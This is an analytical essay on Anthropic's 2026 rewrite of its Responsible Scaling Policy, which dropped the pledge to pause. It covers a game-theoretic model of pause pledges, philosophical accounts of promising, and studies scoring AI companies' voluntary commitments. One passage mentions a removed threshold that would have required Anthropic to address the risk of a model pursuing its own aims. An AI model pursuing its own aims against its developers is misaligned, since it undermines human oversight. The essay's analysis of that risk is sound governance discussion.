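When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it admitted that its capability thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

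Anthropic was also disappointed that governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety, and that the US federal government had made little progress on safety rules. The safeguards for the next levels looked very hard for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

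None of this is enough to justify dropping the pledge. Anthropic wrote it in 2023 to require a pause when it could build a model but could not make it safe, which includes the case where the safeguards are impossible for now. Ambiguous test results are a reason for better tests or for caution, and Anthropic had chosen caution when it activated ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its models needed them. The case for the change therefore depends on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would do more harm than good.

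Version 3.0 states that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the responsible one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor and Gallagher.

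Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave further reasons in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting them so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think either was a good idea for Anthropic. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and worried that burdensome rules with small benefits would discredit safety work inside the company. The old policy had also pressured staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities.

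Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He saw them as a way to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that regulators could adopt, and to create agreement about risks. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had made that commitment.

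Another commenter challenged the argument about careless rivals on the grounds that a company can stop being careful. If a careful developer keeps up with a careless one by acting the same way, it is no longer the careful developer whose presence at the frontier was supposed to help. Anthropic could answer that it kept its existing safeguards and does safety research that a careless company would not. That answer is reasonable for now, but it weakens with each safeguard the company gives up to keep pace.

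The timing also raised suspicion, because Version 3.0 came soon after a large funding round and during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The company denied a link. Karnofsky had worked full time on the policy since January 2025, which suggests that the rewrite was not a sudden response to the Pentagon. The change is harder to separate from commercial motives in general, since the company's own argument was about the downsides of falling behind.

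On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. The company had already published a report on that subject for Opus 4.6, so it probably did not remove the threshold to avoid this particular requirement.

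### What GovAI's researchers thought of the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the pledge, such a release would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company believed its own warnings. They did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admitted high risk but defended the release. They also worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports.

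They argued mainly that the alternatives were worse. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and honored it, the company would have fallen behind. If it had kept the pledge and used the competitor exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that the company admit it would not pause. They also valued the new information about internal models and the reasons for each decision, which no other frontier company published in such a structured way.

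The prospect of a pause can lead a company to build safeguards earlier, and the comparison leaves out this effect. Under version 3.0, Anthropic also still has an incentive to play down a model's added risk, because it can justify a release by arguing that the added risk is small. The main new protection is that the board and the trust must approve.

Williams and Freund also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals without giving up much. They also argued that if the underlying problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

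### Why a pledge to pause is hard to keep

A simple game shows why a company might sincerely want a pause but still break a pledge to pause. Two AI labs each choose to pause or continue. The numbers, which are invented, show how good each outcome is for the lab making the choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lab pauses | 5 | −4 |
| Lab continues | 6 | 2 |

Both labs prefer a joint pause, worth 5 to each, to a race, worth 2 to each. But if its rival pauses, a lab gets 6 by continuing and 5 by pausing, and if its rival continues, it gets 2 by continuing and −4 by pausing. Continuing is therefore better for each lab whatever the other does, so without a pledge both continue.

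Now suppose a lab has pledged to pause and faces a penalty, F, if it continues. The penalty could be lost trust, departing staff or a fine. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 5 by pausing and 6 − F by continuing, so pausing is at least as good when F is 1 or more. If the rival continues, the lab gets −4 by pausing and 2 − F by continuing, so pausing is at least as good only when F is 6 or more.

Suppose the penalty F is 3. If the rival pauses, the lab will pause too, since 5 is better than 3. If the rival continues, the lab will break its pledge, since −1 is better than −4, but it will be worse off than if it had made no pledge, when it would have got 2. For any penalty between 1 and 6, the lab will break an unconditional promise to pause if the rival continues. If the lab instead promises to pause only if the rival does, it can keep that promise, and it faces no penalty for continuing when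 the rival continues.

If the penalty F is raised to 7, the lab will pause no matter what. A rival that knows this and has made no pledge can continue and get 6, while the lab gets −4. If the lab's pledge is instead conditional, a rival that moves first and knows the lab will match it gets 5 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it pauses.

This works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose instead that the lab must choose without knowing, and that its rival will pause with probability *p*. Under a conditional pledge, pausing is worth 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) and continuing is worth (6 − F)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is at least as good when *p* is 6/(5 + F) or more. With a penalty of 3, the lab needs to be at least 75 percent sure that its rival will pause. Anthropic has acknowledged that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its own promises to delay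 are met.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how a party can gain by limiting its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees this may decide not to attack. But the limit has to be real and visible. If the army keeps a boat hidden nearby, it can still retreat, and an enemy who knows about the boat will ignore the burned bridge.

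Anthropic could get out of its pledge because its board could change the policy after consulting the trust. An unnamed board member, quoted by Semafor, described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens, and ordered them not to untie him when he asked. In the game, a company that can rewrite its pledge will compare the loss from breaking it with the loss from changing it, and choose the smaller. A penalty of 6 for breaking a pledge is therefore useless if the company can rewrite it beforehand and lose only 2.

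Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce now but will no longer be the best one to follow later. In 2023, a pledge to pause could bring Anthropic influence and goodwill immediately, while any harm to its business from pausing would come later. By 2026, the company expected to soon reach the levels at which the pledge would be hard to keep, and it said openly that it was restructuring the policy before it got there. Its leaders may have meant the pledge in 2023 and still faced different incentives when it became hard to keep.

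### What the game leaves out

The game treats a rival's behavior as fixed, but a leading company's pledge can change it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind these policies informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law can impose the penalty on both labs. A penalty of 1 would then be enough to sustain a joint pause if each lab expected the other to comply, and a penalty of 6 would make each lab pause whatever it expected the other to do. So a pledge that seems to leave one company worse off in one round could still be worthwhile if it helps bring about such a law. But rivals could also follow Anthropic in dropping promises.

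Labs can also build the required safeguards in time, which avoids the choice between pausing and continuing without them. The best evidence that Anthropic's old policy constrained it comes from its work on such safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain kinds of misuse without something very much like the RSP. The company had to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, run them in its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partners who sold its models to use the filters too. Staff with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a reason to. Karnofsky worked on the policy and may be inclined to credit it, but his account is more believable because he was also unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

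His explanation of why the policy worked at ASL-3 also explains why he wanted to change it. The ASL-3 requirements were ambitious but achievable, so the threat of a pause led people to work on safeguards. When nobody knows how to meet a requirement in time, the same threat may lead people to argue that the requirement does not apply. This reasoning supports replacing unreachable targets with difficult but feasible ones, but it does not explain why Anthropic should make no promise to delay if it misses the feasible ones, such as the Roadmap's goals.

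A pause can also be short or partial. Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like the RSP would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly by itself. But in August 2026, OpenAI held back some of Astra's training for weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This suggests that companies could promise limited pauses even where an open-ended one is unrealistic, though it does not refute Karnofsky, since a delay of weeks sets a company back far less than the years he feared.

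Finally, the game's payoffs are those of the labs, and the public may value the outcomes very differently. A race worth 2 to each lab could be disastrous for everyone else. Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the public is safer if the company stays at the frontier. That holds only if its research and influence reduce the danger by more than its own models add. The policy requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning on the benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research, but only if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and cites its rivals' models to justify going ahead.

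## Does a past pledge or decision leave a company with a moral obligation?

Anthropic may have wronged people who counted on its pledge to pause, even if it was right to drop the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and often criticizes the company, roughly agrees. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Habryka and makes a similar case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his AI newsletter. Some of the company's defenders answer that the policy was never that kind of promise.

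### Promises, policies and single decisions

A company makes a promise when it gives people its word that it will do something, so that they can count on it. A stated policy describes how the company makes decisions now. For example, a university that publishes its admissions criteria can change them for next year without breaking its word, though it would wrong this year's applicants if it changed the criteria after the deadline without telling them. A single past decision, such as Anthropic's choice to withhold its Mythos models from the general public for some months in 2026, gives no assurance about the future.

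One document can contain both policies and promises. The RSP has always been called a policy, but Anthropic wrote in the 2023 version that "we commit to pause" under certain conditions. Mowshowitz describes the 2026 version, by contrast, as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in his follow-up post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*.

Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework", but every genuine promise is voluntary and can still be binding, so the word doesn't settle whether Anthropic was free to drop the pledge afterwards.

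### What turns words into an obligation

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that we must keep promises because of the assurance they give. Suppose a recruit worries that an AI company will build something dangerous. She asks a manager what the company would do, and he tells her that it would pause. He knows she wants assurance and intends to give it, and both of them understand this. On Scanlon's principle, the company must then pause unless she releases it or it has a special justification for going ahead. Breaking its word without either would wrong her, because it would take away an assurance she wanted and the company chose to give.

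Scanlon also describes weaker duties that apply without a promise. People must take care not to give others reasonable but false expectations that they could lose a lot by acting on. Someone who carelessly creates such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough, or the person may have to do what others expected or compensate them.

Other philosophers base the obligation on a social practice. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that promising is a convention that people invented because it lets them cooperate. John Rawls added in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that someone who uses this practice to gain trust and then breaks his word takes unfair advantage of everyone who keeps theirs. Critics object that a broken promise wrongs the person who received it, not the general public. That objection is weaker for a public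 safety pledge, because breaking one does widespread damage. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's reversal made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements.

A third group, including Joseph Raz and David Owens, thinks that people have the power to bind themselves simply by saying that they are bound. The listener gains the right to insist that the speaker follow through, even if she never believed him. This theory and Scanlon's differ on what a company owes skeptics like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction. He said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the RSP. Since he had none, Anthropic gave him no assurance, and on Scanlon's principle it did not owe him a pause. On Raz and Owens's theory, Anthropic owed him one anyway if a public pledge can bind a company to everyone it addresses.

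Skepticism also reveals a circularity in the assurance theory, described by Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). The recruit can feel sure of a pause only if she thinks the company has a reason to keep its word even when doing so is expensive. But according to the theory, the company gets that reason from having made her feel sure. Kolodny and Wallace conclude that assurance depends partly on a social practice of keeping promises. If they are right, a company that treats its pledges as easy to change weakens the practice that made those pledges believable.

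### Can a company promise, and to whom?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can be responsible for what it does if it has procedures for forming judgments and acting on them. Their argument is one response to the doubt that a company, which has no mind of its own, can intend to assure anyone of anything. Everyday business also depends on treating companies as responsible for what they do. A bank that lends to a company for thirty years expects repayment even if everyone who negotiated the loan has left.

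It is harder to say who speaks for the company. A policy the board has approved clearly represents the company's position, while an engineer's remarks at a party usually don't. But if many senior employees describe a pledge in the same way, and the company knowingly lets people believe them, it has at least failed in its duty to guard against false expectations.

A public pledge also has no obvious recipient. If Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, Ben can release her from the promise. The public cannot meet to release Anthropic from a pledge to pause, and Anthropic's board cannot do so on the public's behalf, because the board is part of the company that made the pledge. A pledge that is only published on a website may therefore be more like a vow, which a person can make without owing it to anybody. This comparison is less plausible when employees cite the pledge to persuade a recruit,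 an investor or an official, because each of these people then has a promise of their own to rely on.

### Arguments that the company is free to change course

Some people who defend dropping a pledge deny that the company ever owed anyone anything. Others accept that it did but argue that it has an excuse. The difference matters in practice because a company with a good excuse may still owe something to the people who relied on the pledge.

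The simplest argument against such an obligation is that Anthropic could always change the policy, as Karnofsky noted in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He also noted that the company had warned it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, Anthropic had promised only to follow whichever version was in force.

But a right to make changes does not make every change fair. Tenants whose landlord can revise the house rules expect changes like new laundry room hours, not the loss of their heating. A commenter on Karnofsky's post similarly argued that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, because other projects he had worked on had become almost unrecognizable and a completely new kind of risk policy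 seemed likely to do the same.

His expectation was reasonable, but a reader in 2023 could not have learned of it from the word "commit". Another commenter imagined a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows this, and shares them. If Anthropic reserved the right to drop the pause for any reason, it had only stated a current intention and should have said so. The argument from revision therefore works only if the company stressed its freedom to revise as much when it asked for trust as when it used that freedom.

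A company may also argue that its pledge assumed others would follow. If that assumption was part of the pledge, the company is denying that it has an obligation. Someone who promises to paint a fence if her neighbor buys the paint owes nothing if he doesn't. METR's 2023 proposal for policies like the RSP, which Karnofsky helped develop, suggested such a condition. A developer could continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

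Anthropic's original exception was much narrower, and even the wider one of 2024 treated competition as a special case. Mowshowitz compares it to breaking the glass in an emergency, which is very different from promising to hold back only if everyone else does. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said "we misjudged what the environment would look like". That describes a mistaken forecast, but someone who promises to lend a friend his car because he expects not to need it is still bound if he turns out to need it.

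The claim that keeping the pledge would now do harm is different because it offers an excuse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Every major theory of promising allows for cases like this. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought that a person could break a trivial appointment to help accident victims, but should still feel some compunction and make it up to the friend they left waiting.

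This excuse has two problems in Anthropic's case. First, Anthropic foresaw most of the difficulty. Competition between AI companies was already intense in 2023, and Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not protect their models from state hackers in time. Someone who makes a promise despite warnings that it will be impossible to keep has a weaker excuse than someone surprised by an accident. Second, the company itself judges the harm and profits from the answer. Rawls argued in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) that promises would be useless if people could break them whenever they thought the overall results would be slightly better, because the purpose of a promise is to stop the promisor from making that calculation. Preventing serious harm can still justify breaking a promise, but the company needs to show more than a modest advantage.

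If companies can make promises at all, a pledge still binds a company after its leaders change, just as a new chief executive must still repay the company's old loans. New leaders therefore can't deny the obligation because they didn't make the pledge. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made its pledge, did not argue this. The argument would also do little for Anthropic, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive throughout.

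The case against an obligation is strongest for single decisions. A company that withholds one model has not promised to withhold the next. Circumstances differ, and companies would be less willing to be cautious once if that obliged them to be cautious forever. But a company that presents its past decisions as a reason to trust it invites people to expect similar ones, so it should be able to explain why a new case is different. Suppose Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking abilities and later released a similar one with weaker safeguards. It might point out that other companies' models could already do the same things. For instance, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

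### Did people rely on the RSP?

On 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He doesn't claim that the company should have kept them in all circumstances. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly, and thought that doing so early showed more integrity than quietly breaking the policy later. But he thinks anyone who breaks a promise, even for a good reason, still has to face the consequences.

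The most widely quoted evidence is a comment by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence committing Anthropic to pause, and suggested that the critic had not read the document. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only described what its limits were and had not claimed they would never change.

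Hubinger's words can be read that way. But the critic had asked what the company would do, and Hubinger answered by describing what the document said, which suggests that the company would follow it. Hubinger probably believed this himself, since according to Mowshowitz he predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause at some point. That makes deliberate deception unlikely, though a sincere speaker can still create a false expectation.

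Habryka, who counted more than a dozen assurances from Anthropic employees that the company had bound itself, recalls them telling him to hold it to the thresholds. He says some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. These are one critic's recollections of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports the general picture. Thomas wrote that the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgment and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

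Thomas's admission is the best evidence that people had reason to think Anthropic had made a promise, because he was criticizing himself and his own employer. He also defended the new policy, and pointed out that no version of the RSP had explained exactly what a commitment meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend. That ambiguity gives Anthropic a partial defense, but the company wrote the document and could have clarified it at any time.

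Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, asked Thomas about four ways the pledge might have benefited Anthropic. He thought the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that they had also used it to attract investors. Thomas expected that they had used it to dismiss critics, although he considered Hubinger's comment a bad example. He agreed that the RSP played some part in recruitment. He said the pledge was meant to make similar laws more likely by showing that they could work. He declined to discuss fundraising.

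Karnofsky guessed that there was "at least some truth" in claims that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom. The lack of specifics matters because reliance requires that someone acted differently and is worse off for it, and most of the complaints describe a general mood. Habryka gives a more concrete example, recalling people who wanted the United States to win an AI race against China. When he told them that China would just steal the finished models, they answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If they supported faster development for that reason, they relied on a safeguard that Anthropic never put in place.

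Some people may have built whole careers in reliance on the pledges. One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post estimated that around 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans based on conditional pledges and the tests that would trigger them, at the expense of campaigning for immediate regulation. Others disagreed, arguing that interest in testing AI models came before the pledges, that testing had other benefits, and that much safety research was unrelated to either the pledges or the tests. Anthropic can't be responsible for all of these choices, since many people helped to promote the idea and those who adopted it could read the exceptions.

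The case against Anthropic is strongest where its employees used the pledge to reassure particular people, such as recruits, because those people received something close to a promise in Scanlon's sense. The claim that Anthropic made a binding promise to the whole public is weaker, given the pledge's terms on revision, but the company had a duty to avoid creating false expectations even without such a promise. Karnofsky seems to have met that duty. Habryka, who is otherwise scathing about the company, says that Karnofsky was clear and consistent about the policy's limits. Other company representatives were not always as clear or consistent.

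Amodei had encouraged people to take Anthropic at its word. Speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* while Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, he said that the company, unlike some of its competitors, had a good history of sticking to its commitments. He added "fingers crossed", but a listener would still have taken that history as a reason to believe the pledges Anthropic had yet to fulfill.

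### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode, was dissatisfied with the company's response and published nine examples of conduct that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. His list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

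Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The company had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Its protections against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against it. It had developed Mythos-class models by February but did not release them generally until June, which he thought had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. He also cited its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better, including the draft bill. According to Mowshowitz, he defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility.

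The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it now. But it is a poor answer to someone who relied on the pledge to pause. A man who owes his neighbor money still owes it after giving generously to charity, even if the charity needs the money more. Wanting more flexibility explains why the company changed the policy but doesn't show that it was entitled to, since the pledge was valuable to other people because Anthropic had given up some of that flexibility.

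Mowshowitz considers most of the sacrifices genuine, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company no choice. In his earlier post on the RSP, he had also concluded from Anthropic's refusal to back down in its dispute with the Pentagon that there is more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take a stand later. If that is right, a record of sacrifices can make Anthropic more trustworthy even while its pledges remain unreliable.

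### What Anthropic said about pushing the frontier

An older dispute is similar but much less well documented. Many people in AI safety believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier by releasing models more capable than any its competitors had released, which it now does regularly.

The written record supports a modest version of the belief that Anthropic committed to staying behind the best public models. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It said it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and had begun to release Claude once the gap to the best public models was smaller. These statements describe an aim and a past decision, but do not promise that later models would stay behind. A year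 later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its rivals on most common benchmarks.

The claim that there was a firmer promise rests on what people remember. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, says he left a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would build very powerful models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to advance the public frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, reportedly formed a similar impression. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier, and gave this as a reason for him to worry less. Mowshowitz believed it too. He says the company should have known that people were deciding whether to work for or support it on this basis, and he saw no sign that anyone had corrected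 them.

These accounts agree, so it is unlikely that each listener misheard. But people in the same social circles can also repeat a belief until it sounds like something they were told. Habryka, who thinks the promises were real, admits that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Mowshowitz himself allows that Anthropic may not strictly have promised anything.

Anthropic's defenders have said much the same. Mowshowitz says that people who complained were told the company had never made such a promise. Thomas, however, conceded that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered much more for recruitment than the RSP had. Amodei has defended the strategy in general terms, telling Calvin that Anthropic's plan had always been a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so puts pressure on others to match it. He said he had learned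 repeatedly that this works far better from the frontier.

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges "a real tension", because a company that is ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this for six years, imperfectly and with many mistakes. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can raise standards from second place, Anthropic had less need to take the lead than its defenders have suggested.

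It remains unclear what Amodei told investors in 2022. If he assured them that Anthropic would hold back, that was a promise, and the company needed their consent or a strong justification before it went ahead. If he described the plan at that time, which would be a policy, or spoke loosely and they heard more than he meant, the company was free to change its strategy but should have told people it knew to be relying on the old one. In all three cases, Anthropic owed the investors a clear statement before it released a model that it described as better than its rivals'.

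Some of those people also made money from the change. An investor in Anthropic is much richer because the company did not stay in second place. But if he invested to slow down the AI race, he did not get what he was promised, and the profit does not make up for that.

### What a company owes after a justified change

A company that has good reason to change a pledge should give notice early enough for people to act on it. Karnofsky began pushing for the new RSP in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could follow early discussions of a similar approach from January of that year. Drafts close to the final version circulated widely inside the company for at least three months before Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz says the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. Even before the board decided, Anthropic could have said in 2025 that it was reconsidering the pledge to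 pause, which anyone who joined that autumn because of the pledge would have wanted to know.

Anthropic did much better at giving reasons. It explained the rewrite at length, and Karnofsky answered detailed objections in public. This is not standard practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell reasonable adaptation from backsliding unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. But Anthropic has mostly explained why the new policy is better. People who relied on the old one may also want to know why employees described it as more binding than it was, and so far Thomas has addressed that more directly than the company has.

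Repair is the hardest part, because nobody can give people back the years they spent on a job or a campaign. But Anthropic could still let employees who joined because of the pledge leave without losing money and speak freely about their reasons. It could also offer those who supported voluntary pledges instead of regulation serious help in getting the regulation. In his November essay, Amodei goes some way toward this by proposing laws that would set speed limits on AI development and saying that Anthropic has taken first steps toward following the same rules voluntarily.

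Critics also want the company to be more careful with its language. Soon after the rewrite, Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" under the new policy to publishing some information about its internal models. Habryka objected that the right word was "intending", because the company had just spent considerable effort explaining that its policies were not commitments of the usual kind. Mowshowitz agreed. He also promised that if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost to itself, he would publicly admit he had been wrong.

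Amodei writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Some readers will treat this as a promise and may base decisions on it. Anthropic has not said what evidence would change its mind, who would decide, or whether it would still stop if its competitors did not. It could answer those questions now, before anyone relies on the statement.

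## How often do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Anthropic's pledge to pause was one promise by one company, so it can't show how often AI companies keep their word. Wang and colleagues studied the White House commitments of 2023, deciding what would count as keeping each one and checking all sixteen signatories. On the public evidence, by the end of 2024 the companies had done slightly more than half of what they promised.

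### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. It got no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none. They ignored leaks and news reports. The two scorers agreed on 363 judgments, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the others. This is only moderate agreement, because companies earned about half of all the points,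 so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

OpenAI had the highest score:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Points available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 |
| Security of model weights | 2 | 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 |
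| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 5 | 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 3 | 4 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **30** |

OpenAI earned 25 of 30 points, or 83.3 percent. It lost one point on model weight security because it showed no program for detecting insider threats, and two on reporting because it did not adequately describe its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses. The other two lost points were for empowering trust and safety teams and for helping citizens understand AI, which no company earned.

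Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the total score, while rewards for reporting flaws make up a fifteenth. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85 percent, but the average for all companies would fall from 53 to 49 percent. The scores also depend on which promises are included. Anthropic scored 80 percent, and three of the six points it missed were for the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, which has little to do with whether its models are safe.

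Google scored 77 percent, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with four points, or 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. The two extra months can hardly explain this gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business practices better. Inflection's score supports this explanation, since it also signed in July but was a much smaller company, and it scored only 37 percent.

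Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent. But many made no audio or image models and got all four points because they had nothing to mark. If this commitment were left out, such a company with 11 of 30 points would have 7 of 26, or 27 percent. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average on any other commitment.

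Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The study gives two averages, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, because its score tables give Palantir full marks while its text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewards for reporting flaws and 35 percent on red-teaming. The low score for red-teaming is striking because red-teaming was the first promise on the list, and companies had described such testing as essential to successful products.

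### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers newer models, but only part of it concerns promises. It grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI in general. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used public material and a survey answered by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai.

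Seven outside experts assigned the grades, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each graded only the areas in their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The table shows the overall results and three of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

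| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
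| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, from December 2025. A drop that small may not mean the company behaved worse, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions.

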